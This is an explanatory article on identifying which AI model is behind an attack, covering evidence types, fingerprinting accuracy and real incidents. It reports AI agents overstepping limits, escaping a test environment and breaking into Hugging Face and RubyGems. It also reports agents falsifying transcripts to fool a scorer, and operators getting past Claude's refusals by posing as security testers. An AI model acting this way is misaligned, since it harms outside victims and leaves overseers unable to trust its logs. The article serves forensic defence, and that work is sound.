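# Identifying Which AI Model Is Behind Malicious Activity

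## What it means to identify the model behind an attack

Identifying the model behind an attack means working out, from the evidence the attack left, which AI model chose the attacker's actions. The attack may be an intrusion into a company's servers, a fraud carried out through messages, or a program that copies itself from machine to machine. When people typed the commands themselves or wrote the scripts that issued them, investigators mainly asked who was responsible. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026), a study of break-ins by AI agents, adds the question of what is carrying out the attack.

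Which model was used in an attack and who used it are separate questions. Thousands of unrelated people may use the same model, so identifying it does not identify the attacker, and a known criminal group can change models from one week to the next. Tracing an agent's action back to the instruction that caused it is a further task. *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of the traces that AI systems leave, lists it among the tasks for which investigators still need new techniques.

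Identifying the model usually begins once there is some reason to suspect that an AI is involved, since a person at a keyboard or an ordinary script can produce much the same log entries. Websites try to tell people from programs with puzzles called CAPTCHAs, but *CAPTA* (Yan, Huang and Duan, 2026) points out that agents now solve many of them.

Identifying the model is useful even when nobody can name the attacker. Defenders can track the model across attacks and test their defences against it. If a company runs the model as a service, it can look for the account used in the attack and close it.

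### Models, weights and harnesses

The models are mostly large language models, which are neural networks that continue a given text. Training such a network produces a very long list of numbers called the weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and powerful enough computers can run the model.

A model by itself only produces text. To act, it needs a harness, the software that gives it instructions and tools and runs it in a loop. The model and harness together make an agent. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop for agents that repair software. The model outputs a request to read a file, and the harness reads the file and returns its contents. The model then outputs an edit and a request to run a test. The harness carries out both and returns the result, and the model generates the next step, which may be to revise, check again or stop. An intruder's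 agent works the same way, but with network scanners and stolen passwords instead of files and tests.

The harness has its own characteristic behaviors, such as how long it lets a slow command run before stopping it, and some of these are visible from the target. Pasquini and colleagues therefore try to identify the model and its harness together, a pair they call the adversary configuration. For an investigator who cares only about the model, the harness is mostly a complication, since the same model may act differently under a different harness.

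How far an investigation can get depends a good deal on who holds the model's weights. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and everyone else sends requests to a service run by the developer or a partner, who can log them. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone may download, run and modify the model. If attackers run it on their own hardware, no company has a log of their requests, but they may also use a commercial host that keeps records. A stolen model is a closed model whose weights somebody has copied without permission and runs outside the developer's control, so the developer has no log of those requests either.

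Staeves and colleagues use "theft" to mean making a functionally identical copy of a proprietary model, which could include training a new model on the old one's answers. Such an imitation has its own weights, so proving that somebody made one is a different task from recognising a copied file.

### Five levels of answer

"Which model was it?" can have a correct answer at any of five levels:

- the developer, for example the Chinese company DeepSeek;
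- the model family, for example DeepSeek's V4 series;
- the exact version, for example V4-Flash as opposed to V4-Pro;
- the exact weights, which may be the developer's own file or somebody's altered copy;
- the deployment, meaning the particular installation that ran those weights, with its servers, account, harness and instructions.

If investigators correctly conclude that an intruder's agent ran on DeepSeek's V4-Flash, whose weights are public, they know the model's developer, family and version. But the intruder may have fine-tuned the model, or trained it further, so that it no longer refuses to write attack code. Fine-tuning changes the weights, but the altered copy can still write and act much like the original. Investigators also can't tell from the version whether the model ran on the intruder's own machine, at a hosting company with thousands of customers, or through DeepSeek's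 service. Only a hosting company or DeepSeek would have a log of the requests.

A billing record may point to one account at one hour without showing which model version answered, because a service can advertise one model and quietly pass requests to another. Wang and colleagues study this kind of substitution. They note that a claim about a model may concern its family, its version, the endpoint (the address at which a service answers) or the routing of a single request, and that evidence for one does not prove the others.

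Test results call for the same caution, because the researcher's labels also identify models only at a particular level. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) examines whether token counts (the number of units into which a service divides a text) can show that two services run models of the same family. Its family labels come from providers' catalogues and public model names. These labels are adequate for that test, but two matching labels don't prove that one model descends from the other, let alone that anyone stole weights.

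Much of the research looks for a fingerprint, a pattern in a model's outputs, behaviour or weights that arises from training and helps distinguish that model from others. A fingerprint that works at one level of detail may fail at a finer one. LLMmap (Pasquini et al., 2025), for example, is a tool that recognises a model's version from its answers to eight chosen queries. *FLIPS* (2026), which aims to tell individual instances apart, notes that LLMmap was not designed or evaluated for that task.

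### What a defender may hold

The evidence available to a defender runs from a few log entries to a full account of the model's use. In rough order, from least to most:

1. Traces on the attacked system: the requests it received, the commands the intruder ran, and their timing. Together these make up the telemetry, and most victims have at least some of it.
2. Text the agent wrote, such as a phishing message, a ransom note or program code. Inventing a false identity for a registration form involves many more free choices than opening a web page, and so gives away more.
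3. A chance to converse with the agent, as the target of a scam may have. Here the investigator can choose the questions.
4. Files from the agent's own server, among them settings, session logs and access keys. In a campaign that Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 described in July 2026, files that the attacker had exposed by mistake named both the model, DeepSeek, and the harness, Hermes Agent.
5. The weights themselves, if investigators get hold of the machine that ran them.
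6. The provider's records of requests, responses and payments.

Investigators seldom move up this list step by step. A victim may go straight from log entries to a provider's records if the provider cooperates, but if the attacker ran the model privately, no such records exist. Staeves and colleagues note that usage and billing logs may be the only evidence left when investigators cannot access the model itself. They add that the access keys and service addresses in configuration files can link an installation to the outside services it depends on and to the people responsible for it.

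Having a model's weights may not be enough to identify it. If the file exactly matches a published one, investigators know which weights they have. If someone has altered the weights, identification is harder. Staeves and colleagues say that established forensic techniques cannot determine whether a model is the product of theft. They generally advise starting with conventional evidence, such as documents, audit results and version histories, and examining the model itself late in the investigation.

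*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) divides investigations into similar levels. With white-box access, investigators have the weights and the training data. With grey-box access, they have logs, instructions and settings but not the model. With black-box access, they see only inputs, outputs and outward behaviour. Confidence is highest with white-box access and lowest with black-box access. The paper concerns investigations of an AI system that has done harm, where everyone knows which system it was and an outside regulator can often still query it. The victim of an intrusion usually has less access than such a regulator, and can neither query the agent nor see its replies.

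Two of Dehghantanha and Homayoun's observations apply directly to identifying a model. The evidence that best explains an incident is often the hardest for the party first affected to get, because it stays with the provider. The provider may also update or retire the model between the incident and the inquiry, so an investigator who tests the service afterwards may be testing a different model or version. They call the missing safeguard "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped link between an observed behaviour and the version and settings that produced it. They add that the EU's AI Act points towards a need for this but does not define a mechanism.

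### Active, passive and blind observation

Pasquini and colleagues distinguish three kinds of fingerprinting by whether the investigator can choose what the model reads and see what it writes. Fingerprinting is active when the investigator can submit queries to the model and read its outputs, either directly or through an application. It is passive when the investigator can only observe outputs to queries that somebody else controls. It is blind when the investigator cannot see the outputs and can observe only the effects of the agent's actions on its surroundings.

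Questioning a scam agent in a chat is active identification, while reading a collection of its phishing messages is passive. Working from the logs of a server that an agent broke into is both passive and blind, and victims are normally in this position. LLMmap is of no direct use to them because it has to send its own queries and read the replies.

However, the defender controls what the agent finds on the system and can arrange it so that the agent has to make choices that help identify its model. Yan and colleagues replace a website's CAPTCHA with multiple-choice questions that have no right answer. When asked 20 times to pick a colour of the rainbow, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.7-Flash chose red every time, while GPT-5.6-Luna and Claude-Sonnet-5 chose blue every time. The defender never addresses the model directly but still sets the question and receives the answer. The boundary between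 active and passive methods is therefore not always sharp, and it is more important to ask what a method requires its user to control and see.

### Accuracy, and models that are not on the list

Most identification methods compare the evidence with reference samples from a list of candidate models. In closed-set identification, the true model is certain to be on the list and the method must choose one. The usual measure is top-1 accuracy, the share of cases in which the highest-ranked candidate is the right one. This score depends partly on the length of the list, since random guessing is right one time in seven with seven candidates but only one time in 25 with 25. It also depends on which models are listed. If the list has only one model from each family, a method can score well by recognising families, even if it can't tell versions within a family apart.

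Open-set identification also allows the answer that the true model is not on the list. This better matches an investigator's situation, because new models appear constantly and anyone can alter an open-weight one.

Suppose a method with a top-1 accuracy of 99% on its listed models is applied to 1,000 attacks, 500 by listed models and 500 by unlisted ones. It names the right model in 495 of the attacks by listed models. It also names a listed model for each of the other 500 attacks, and all of those answers are wrong. Fewer than half of its answers are correct, although the 99% figure was accurate for the test that produced it. *AdaptPrint* (2026) defines any accepted answer as a false acceptance when the true model is not among the candidates.

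The usual remedy is to name the best-scoring candidate only if its score passes a threshold, and otherwise to return "unknown". Raising the threshold reduces false positives but makes the method miss more true matches. The false positive rate is the share of cases without a true match in which the method reports one anyway. Here, that is the share of attacks by unlisted models that the method attributes to a listed one. Face recognition has the same problem. According to *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026), the US standards institute NIST counts a false positive when a search for somebody outside the gallery returns a person in it.

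Yan and colleagues measured the trade-off with 20 listed and five unlisted models. They first set the threshold to reject about 1% of answers from listed models. The method then identified 98.6% of the listed models correctly but recognised only 79.7% of the unlisted ones as unknown, a false positive rate of about 20%. At those rates, the 1,000 attacks above would produce about 493 correct names and 100 false ones. With a stricter threshold, which rejected about 10% of listed models, the method recognised 94.5% of unlisted models but correctly identified only 89.8% of listed ones. Shortening the list to five models also helped, and the method then recognised 95.5% of unlisted models even at the more lenient threshold.

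The drop was steeper in Wang and colleagues' study, which identifies coding agents by how they carry out set tasks. Among 24 listed models, top-1 accuracy was between 91% and 99%, depending on the harness. When they listed 16 models and also tested four unlisted ones, the method correctly identified and accepted 71% to 76% of samples from listed models and wrongly accepted 12% to 15% of samples from unlisted models. Their reproduction of LLMmap wrongly accepted 90% to 100% of the unlisted samples. The comparison somewhat favours the newer method, which had prior exposure to four other unlisted models, while LLMmap's detector had none. Both studies tested few unlisted models, so the rates could change with a different selection.

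Results could change most if the unlisted models were close relatives of listed ones. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026), which traces images to the generators that made them, found that fine-tuned versions of a listed family were the hardest to reject as unknown, while generators of a distinct lineage were much easier. The size of the effect may differ for language models. Naming the parent model would not be an error if an investigator wanted only the family. But an attacker who fine-tunes a popular open-weight model to stop it refusing requests creates such a relative, and a method that lists only the original may well name the original with high confidence.

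## How models have been identified in real incidents

In most incidents where the model behind an attacker's agent is publicly known, its name came from a record. Usually the model's developer kept that record, but in a few cases investigators found it on the attacker's server or inside malware. In the best-documented case, the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, the victim had extensive logs of the attack but could not identify the model.

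### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face, which runs a website where people publish models and datasets, itself detected an intrusion into its servers and made it public on 16 July in *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The intruder had uploaded a dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes datasets, which let it run its own code on one of the company's servers. From there it collected passwords and access keys and moved into several internal groups of servers over a weekend.

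Hugging Face used its own AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, reconstruct their sequence, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoy activity. It found that the intruder was an autonomous agent system spread over many short-lived computing environments, and that the system's harness seemed to come from security research. It could not tell which model the attacker used, or whether it was a hosted model whose safety rules had been bypassed or an open-weight model that had none.

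Both guesses were wrong. The agents ran on OpenAI's models, inside OpenAI, during a test for which the company had deliberately reduced the models' refusals. The model responsible for most of the activity had never been released, so an investigator could not have identified it by comparing the logs with every model then available.

On 27 July, Hugging Face published a more detailed reconstruction of the attack, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. According to the summary reprinted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company rebuilt these actions from the agent's own logs. It retrieved the logs from an outside server that the agent had taken over and used as its base, and checked them against records from its own platform. Much of the material was scrambled, and noze's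 *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators recovered after reproducing the agent's encoding key.

Even an agent's own log may not include its model's name. The server that Hugging Face searched executed the agent's commands, but the models ran in OpenAI's research environment, and the records of which model generated which command stayed there.

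### How OpenAI made the connection

OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer. In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI wrote that it made contact on 17 July to check whether the breach had affected its own data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference, gives the date as 16 July. In both accounts, OpenAI did not yet suspect its own agents.

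On 19 July a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity around Artifactory, a store of software packages that the company ran for its research agents. Staff traced the activity to a run of ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can find and exploit software flaws. At first they saw no link with Hugging Face. They then found that the agents had been keeping files, including Hugging Face credentials, in somebody's account at an outside storage service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1.

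On 20 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to its own break-in. The agents had found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, where an unrelated intruder could also have found them, so OpenAI concluded only that the two companies were possibly investigating the same incident. But Hugging Face had also found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account, and an unrelated intruder is unlikely to have left both. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

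The credentials, the server name and the storage account connected the attack to OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI's records showed which models had been running on them. None of this evidence concerned how a model writes or behaves. The server name in Hugging Face's own logs pointed to OpenAI, but by itself it could also have meant that someone had broken into OpenAI and was attacking from there, which only OpenAI could rule out.

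The records were useful only once someone checked them with the right question in mind. OpenAI received an alert about network scanning as early as 27 June, and its responders also traced that alert to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that the agent first tried to escape around 9 July and that staff noticed clues in internal logs on the weekend of 18 to 19 July. Hugging Face had already called the FBI by the time OpenAI alerted it, according to Satter, Seetharaman and Cai in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. Their sources added that OpenAI often runs several evaluations at once, which produce more data than employees can easily follow. OpenAI told Reuters that the news agency's reporting contained several inaccuracies but did not say what they were.

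### Which model did what

OpenAI released details about the models in stages. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) named GPT-5.6 Sol and mentioned a more capable pre-release model. A week later, it added that this second model was an internal research prototype, never intended for release. The August report describes the prototype, which did most of the damage, as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and trained for persistence and for collaboration among agents, but does not name it.

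OpenAI could use its internal records to distinguish what each model did in much more detail. Agents running the prototype carried out the main steps of the break-in. They read files from Hugging Face's production servers, took control of machines there, and reached private code and the company's messaging system. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. OpenAI lists one Sol agent that created a repository with exposed credentials, another that ran code on a single server but failed to get wider access, and two that read or copied rows of private data.

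The GPT-5.6 agent that ran code on the server relied on an exploit that other agents had already used. The agents had been exchanging techniques through a message board they had improvised inside Artifactory. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

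Investigators often connect two attacks because the same tool or exploit appears in both. If agents share tools in this way, such a match is weak evidence that the same model was behind both. On 19 July, agents running a third OpenAI model found key material and code that the earlier agents had left in Artifactory's storage, and used them to regain administrator access to Artifactory. This happened on OpenAI's own systems and was not part of the Hugging Face intrusion. An outsider who saw only the forged credentials might well have concluded that the same model had come back.

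### How far a developer's records can be trusted

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. They took no payment for the assessment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published. They analysed agents that started on GPT-5.6 Sol separately from those that started on the prototype, which gives some outside support to OpenAI's claim that both models took part. However, their analysis relies on data OpenAI supplied, and they did not set out to verify OpenAI's report.

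Wijk and colleagues also found that some of the transcripts were partly false. The agents had worked out how to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran, and they did this at least once in roughly 7% of the transcripts examined. The agents' recorded reasoning suggests that they wanted to fool the test's automated scorer, which they wrongly expected to read the transcripts. All the falsification that Wijk and colleagues saw was small in scale and concerned the commands. They describe no case in which an agent changed the record of which model it was running on.

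Still, a log is weaker evidence if the agent under investigation could write to it. In the Hugging Face case, the victim kept its own records on different machines, which partly guards against this problem. The victim's reconstruction and OpenAI's describe the same two routes into the dataset software and the same outside base. In July, noze compared the two accounts and found no contradiction, but pointed out that no independent forensic examination had confirmed either.

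How much to trust a developer's claim also depends on what the developer stands to gain from it. When OpenAI admitted that its own agents had broken into another company, its executives were preparing for a possible stock-market listing, according to Satter and colleagues, so a false confession would be difficult to explain. A developer's denial would deserve less confidence. So would a statement that it had searched its logs and found nothing, because the search may have been poor.

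### Developers that find an attack in their own logs

In the GTG-1002 case, the model's developer detected the activity itself. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that it had noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent, in mid-September. It investigated for ten days, closed the accounts involved and notified the organisations affected. The operators had attacked about 30 targets and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work.

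Hugging Face started from a break-in without knowing which model was involved, while Anthropic started from its own model and accounts and traced the activity to the targets. Because the requests had passed through its own service, Anthropic could read the operators' instructions as well as the commands that followed. It reported, for example, that the operators had got past Claude's refusals by posing as employees of a security firm doing defensive testing, which logs on a victim's server would not show.

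Such records are about the strongest possible evidence of which model was used, because the company that logged the requests also ran the model. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, but a request log shows only which account sent a request, and linking that account to a government takes other evidence. Anthropic's logs also could not show whether the operators were using another company's model at the same time. Anthropic did not publish technical indicators, such as network addresses or file signatures, that would have let other researchers look for the same activity.

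Developers have also identified their own models after accidents involving their agents. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had accessed outside systems without authorisation, the fourth such case according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*. In such accidents, the developer runs the agent and keeps the logs, so identification depends on whether it checks them and chooses to publish what it finds.

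### Files from the attacker's own machines

If an attacker runs an open-weight model privately, or uses a provider that will not cooperate, investigators may still identify the model through the attacker's carelessness. In the Unit 42 case, for example, investigators found the names DeepSeek and Hermes Agent in the attacker's exposed files.

These files came from the attacker's side of the operation, where the attacker sets up the harness and chooses the model. This is the main difference from the logs Hugging Face recovered, which came from a machine the agent was using as a base.

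The files differ in what they prove. A settings file records which model the harness was set to call when the file was last saved. The attacker may have switched models since then, or may never have used that configuration in an attack. A session log is better evidence because it contains the exchanges with the model, and investigators can match the commands and their times with what happened on the victim's system. If a command appears in the session log a second before it appears in the victim's log, the session very probably drove the attack. An access key identifies an account at a provider, and the provider can look up the requests made with that key. However, several people may share the key, or an intruder may have stolen it.

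These files usually give the model's name as the attacker typed it or as the service reported it. Software for running models locally generally lets users give a model any name, and a reseller may have substituted a different model. An attacker who expects investigators to find the files could also plant a false name by editing one line, though there is little sign that attackers do this yet. A full session log is harder to fake convincingly because its contents have to match the victim's records at many points.

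### Model names inside malware

Some malicious programs query a language model while they run. To do so, they must contain an address to send requests to, instructions for the model and, normally, the model's name. An analyst who takes the program apart can read all three.

LAMEHUG, an early example, was a malicious program emailed to Ukrainian officials. CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, described it in July 2025. The program contained written descriptions of tasks, such as collecting information about the computer, which it sent to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It then ran the commands the model returned. CERT-UA linked the attack with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group associated with Russian military intelligence.

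LAMEHUG used a Chinese model run by Hugging Face, an American service, and the suspected attackers were Russian. The nationality of a model's developer therefore does not indicate the attacker's nationality. Because the requests went through a host, there may be a record of which access key sent them, when they were sent, and what they contained.

In August 2025, the security company ESET reported PromptLock, a ransomware program that encrypts a victim's files so that its operator can demand payment. PromptLock used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to write small scripts that searched for files, copied them and encrypted them. It called the model through Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machines, so OpenAI would have had no record of the requests.

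ESET correctly identified the model that PromptLock was written to call, but the program came from researchers at New York University, not criminals. They had written it as an academic prototype and uploaded it to VirusTotal, a service where analysts share suspicious files, and ESET found it there. ESET said from the start that the program looked like a proof of concept and that it had seen no attacks, but some of the later coverage still treated PromptLock as a new criminal weapon. A model's name inside a program shows which model the program would call if somebody ran it. Other evidence, such as an infected computer or a provider's request log, is needed to show that somebody did.

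The model name in the malware can also be out of date by the time of an attack. If the malware requests a model from a service by a general name, the service may supply whatever version is current. If it calls a server the attacker controls, the attacker can replace the model there without changing the malware. Two victims could then have identical copies of the malware even though different models were used in the attacks.

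### Attribution from what agents leave in public

In one group of cases, outsiders traced the activity to a developer before the developer did. On 11 May 2026, hundreds of malicious packages began to appear on RubyGems, a public library of software written in the Ruby language. RubyGems then stopped accepting new users for several days. Four months later, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, attributed the packages to OpenAI's agents. They based the attribution on the packages themselves, without access to the agents' reasoning or OpenAI's logs.

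Their evidence included hundreds of packages with "oai" in the name or author field, and code that looked as though a language model had written it. The agents had also fetched 49 of the same files as an earlier group of agents that had turned a little-known German wiki into a message board. OpenAI had already confirmed that the wiki agents were its own. The retrieval methods matched too. According to Infosecurity Magazine, 1,397 packages mentioned r.jina.ai, a service that fetches web pages for users and that the wiki agents had also used heavily.

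This evidence varies in strength. Anyone can type "oai" into an author field, and knowing that a language model wrote the code narrows the search very little in 2026. In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, Willison (2026) finds the similarity to the wiki case most convincing. The dates support him. The packages appeared in May and the report on the wiki came out in September, so nobody could have copied the pattern from that report to incriminate OpenAI.

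OpenAI then confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems to reach the internet and retrieve public information during what it called benign tasks. Kitts and colleagues had also accused the agents of trying to steal users' access keys. The confirmation established that OpenAI had developed and operated the agents, but OpenAI did not name a model in the statement that Infosecurity Magazine quotes.

Willison asked whether OpenAI had failed to find the attack in its logs or had found it and kept quiet. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that employees learned of the attack only after the outside researchers had found it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. If they are right, OpenAI missed an attack involving hundreds of public files despite spending weeks investigating its agents' behaviour after the Hugging Face intrusion.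 That is a strong reason not to treat a developer's silence as evidence that its models were not involved.

Each confirmed case makes the next attribution easier. In September Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, found signs that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts in May and used them to test the site for weaknesses. A researcher at the security company SentinelOne told Reuters that the activity matched the agents' known behaviour "to a tee". Von Arx agreed, though her support is not fully independent because she had helped establish what the known behaviour was. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the May event and had notified Hugging Face about the activity Wiedermann-Moeller flagged. The researchers had told Reuters that the activity appeared to go further than OpenAI's report described.

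Of these cases, RubyGems is the closest to an identification by fingerprint, because the researchers recognised a pattern of behaviour they had seen before. But they compared the cases by eye, without a measured error rate, and the pattern may come as much from the agents' tasks as from their weights. Both groups of agents were looking up documents on the web and using similar workarounds to reach them. A different model with the same tasks and restrictions might have used the same services. The comparison is good evidence that both groups had the same operator.

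Neither watermarks nor tested fingerprinting methods helped settle any of these cases. *Dead drops in public*, by security analysts writing in SC Media, catalogues 544 objects that the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion stored in two public repositories. The analysts retrieved 510 of them, including the source code of dozens of tools. These files could serve as a reference sample for fingerprinting the same models elsewhere, but researchers would again need OpenAI's records to determine which model wrote each file.

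## Identifying a model from its commands and browsing behaviour

The researchers who linked the RubyGems packages to OpenAI's agents compared two sets of behaviour by eye. A classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories, can similarly compare an attack log with recorded sessions of known models, and researchers can measure its error rate. It needs only evidence that most victims already have, such as the commands an intruder ran or the pages it opened. The defender doesn't have to question the agent or run decoy services designed to reveal which model it uses.

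In published tests, these classifiers work well when a new session closely resembles the recorded ones. Their accuracy falls sharply when the same model is given a different task, and falls roughly to chance when it runs in a different harness.

### From a log to a verdict

Security analysts were turning command logs into fingerprints of attacks before anyone tried to identify models from them. *LogPrecis* uses a language model to label each part of a malicious shell session (a series of typed commands) with the attacker's aim, and treats the sequence of aims as the attack's fingerprint. It reduced about 400,000 different attacks, recorded by decoy servers over two years, to a few thousand fingerprints. Two attacks with the same fingerprint pursued the same aims in the same order, but the fingerprint doesn't show whether a person, a script or a particular model chose the steps.

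To identify a model, researchers first record many sessions by each candidate model. They convert each session into the same list of measurements, called features, and train a classifier to predict the model from them. The classifier can then score each candidate from the features of an attack log.

Suppose an agent has the harmless task of finding out why a program stopped, and the log shows these commands, with the time of each in seconds:

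```
 0   whoami && pwd
 4   ls -la
 9   cat notes.txt
15   find . -name "*.log" 2>/dev/null | head -20
26   wc -l app.log
30   tail -n 5 app.log
```

The agent checks which account and folder it is in, lists the files and reads a note. It then searches for log files, counts the lines in one and reads the last five. The gaps between commands are 4, 5, 6, 11 and 4 seconds, with a median of 5. Two of the six command lines join several programs, two limit the amount of output, and one discards error messages. An analyst could also record which programs appear and the order in which they usually run.

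Suppose that in the recorded sessions, model A usually waits about 5 seconds and joins programs in a third of its lines, while model B waits about 12 seconds and joins them in most lines. The classifier would attribute the six commands to model A. Six commands are too few for a reliable identification, but a longer log provides the same kinds of features.

All of these features could change even if the model stayed the same. If the harness added seven seconds to each step and its instructions asked for as few steps as possible, model A's gaps would grow to about 12 seconds and it would probably join more commands. The classifier would then probably label it model B. If the harness shortened long outputs automatically, the model might add `head -20` less often. On a different task, such as checking free disk space, the agent might run only `df -h`, and the log would contain almost none of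 the habits the classifier had learned.

### Shell commands in a simulated attack

Ediga and Chattopadhyay (2026) applied this approach to AI agents doing penetration testing, or trying to break into a system to find its weaknesses. Their method, Trace, identifies an agent's model family from the shell commands the agent runs on a honeypot, a decoy system that records what attackers do. The scenario resembled a capture-the-flag contest, in which players break into a machine to find a hidden piece of text.

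Trace identified the correct model family in 98% of sessions, according to Pasquini and colleagues. Guessing among the seven candidate models would have been right about 14% of the time. This is good evidence that a defender can distinguish some models by their shell commands alone, without seeing the text the models write to themselves.

But the test was closed-set, and the classifier learned from the same kind of sessions it had to identify. Pasquini and colleagues point out that the test also covered only one model per family and one scenario, with no variations of the task.

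With only one model per family in the test, a correct family name may only mean that the classifier recognised that version. Testing one DeepSeek model, for example, doesn't show whether the next one will behave the same way. If the next one behaves differently, Trace may assign it to the wrong family.

*Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compares how ten coding agents work and finds that their habits identify them, but that similar models, or models related by distillation, behave more alike. A model that one company trained on another company's outputs might therefore behave like the other company's models.

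In the single scenario, every agent faced the same machine, with the same files and weaknesses, so the classifier may have partly learned the route each model usually takes through that machine. If one model always tries the web server before the database, for example, that habit can't help identify it on a machine that has neither.

### Clicks, scrolls and pauses

In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) studied browsing agents rather than intruders. They tested whether a website could tell which model was behind a visiting agent, and what happens when the task and the harness change. They see identification mainly as a danger to the agent's user, because a malicious site could choose a trick that works on that model, but a defender could use the same method.

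The researchers gave 14 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and several smaller open-weight models, questions to research on Wikipedia and products to find on Amazon. The 1,050 tasks were divided into two sets for each site. Every model used the same harness, Midscene.js, which shows the model screenshots and turns its decisions into clicks and key presses. A script in each page recorded clicks, scrolls, key presses and page changes, with times to the nearest millisecond.

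Lugoloobi and colleagues calculated 41 features from each session. Some were counts, such as the number of clicks or pages. Others described timing, such as the delay before the first action and how much the pauses varied. The rest covered where on the screen the agent clicked, how far it scrolled, how often it went back and how far down the page it was when it left. Their best classifier combined the results of hundreds of decision trees, each of which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features.

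They report results as F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. Precision is the share of sessions attributed to a model that came from it, and recall is the share of that model's sessions that the classifier correctly identified. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, so a precision of 80% and a recall of 60% give an F1 of about 69%. Averaged over the 14 models, F1 was between 73% and 79% depending on the set of tasks, compared with about 7% for guessing.

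The paper's headline figure of 96% is the score for one model, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, on one set of Wikipedia questions. The same classifier scored only 45% for GLM-4.6V-Flash on one of the shopping sets. Scores also depended on the number of candidate models. With only two candidates, the average was about 97% on the same Wikipedia questions.

Eight of the 14 models had another model from the same family on the list, so this test partly covers telling such models apart, which Trace's test could not. When Lugoloobi and colleagues asked the classifier for the family instead of the exact model, its average score rose by only one to three percentage points. That suggests most of its mistakes confused models from different families. They also found no significant link between how well a model did the tasks and how easy it was to identify, so the classifier was not simply separating strong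 models from weak ones.

Timing was the most useful kind of evidence, so the classifier may have been recognising the computers that ran the models rather than the models themselves. To check this, Lugoloobi and colleagues ran three open-weight models on two serving programs, which load a model and answer requests. A classifier trained on sessions from one program and tested on sessions from the other still scored 83% to 84%, and 70% to 73% without timing features. They did not vary the type of processor or the location of the servers, either of which could change the timing. An intruder using a distant or overloaded server might well produce different timing from the reference sessions.

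### New tasks, new sites and new harnesses

The classifier's accuracy dropped sharply on sessions unlike those it had learned from:

| What the classifier learned from | Candidates | Average F1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| The same set of tasks | 14 | 73–79% |
| The other set of tasks on the same site | 14 | 41–56% |
| Both sets of tasks on the same site | 14 | 71–81% |
| Tasks on the other site | 14 | 26–30% |
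| The same tasks in the same harness | 6 | 80–83% |
| The same tasks in a different harness | 6 | 10–21% |
| The same tasks in both harnesses | 6 | 74–81% |

For some models, the score dropped almost to zero. The classifier scored 91% and 97% at identifying Qwen3.5-27B on the two sets of Wikipedia questions when it was trained on the same set, but 1% and 2% when it was trained on the other. The two sets used the same model, harness and website, and differed only in their questions.

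These figures come from browsing, so they don't show how far Trace's 98% would fall in a new scenario, but they are a strong reason to expect it to fall. Training on both sets of tasks restored the accuracy. A website can do this because it can collect many sessions of the kind it usually sees, but a victim of an intrusion seldom knows the agent's instructions and may have no recorded sessions with a similar task.

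Changing the harness reduced accuracy even more. The second harness, Browser Use, gives the model the text of the page's code as well as screenshots. A classifier trained on one harness was nearly useless on the other, with accuracy close to the 17% or so expected from guessing among six models. It would still have named a model for every session, so an investigator who didn't know that the harness was new couldn't have told from the name alone that the result was unreliable.

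### Recognising the software instead of the model

Other studies of web agents identify the harness or product, and their results are easy to misread as identifying the model. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) distinguished six agents from one another, from human visitors and from ordinary web crawlers with 100% accuracy. Three of the agents, the open-source frameworks AutoGen, Skyvern and Browser Use, all ran GPT-5.4-mini, so the differences among them came from the frameworks.

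The other three were computer-using agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each has its own model and its own surrounding software, so telling the agents apart doesn't show whether the model or the software made the difference. *FP-Agent* (2026), which studies seven browsing agents, has the same problem because its categories are also whole products.

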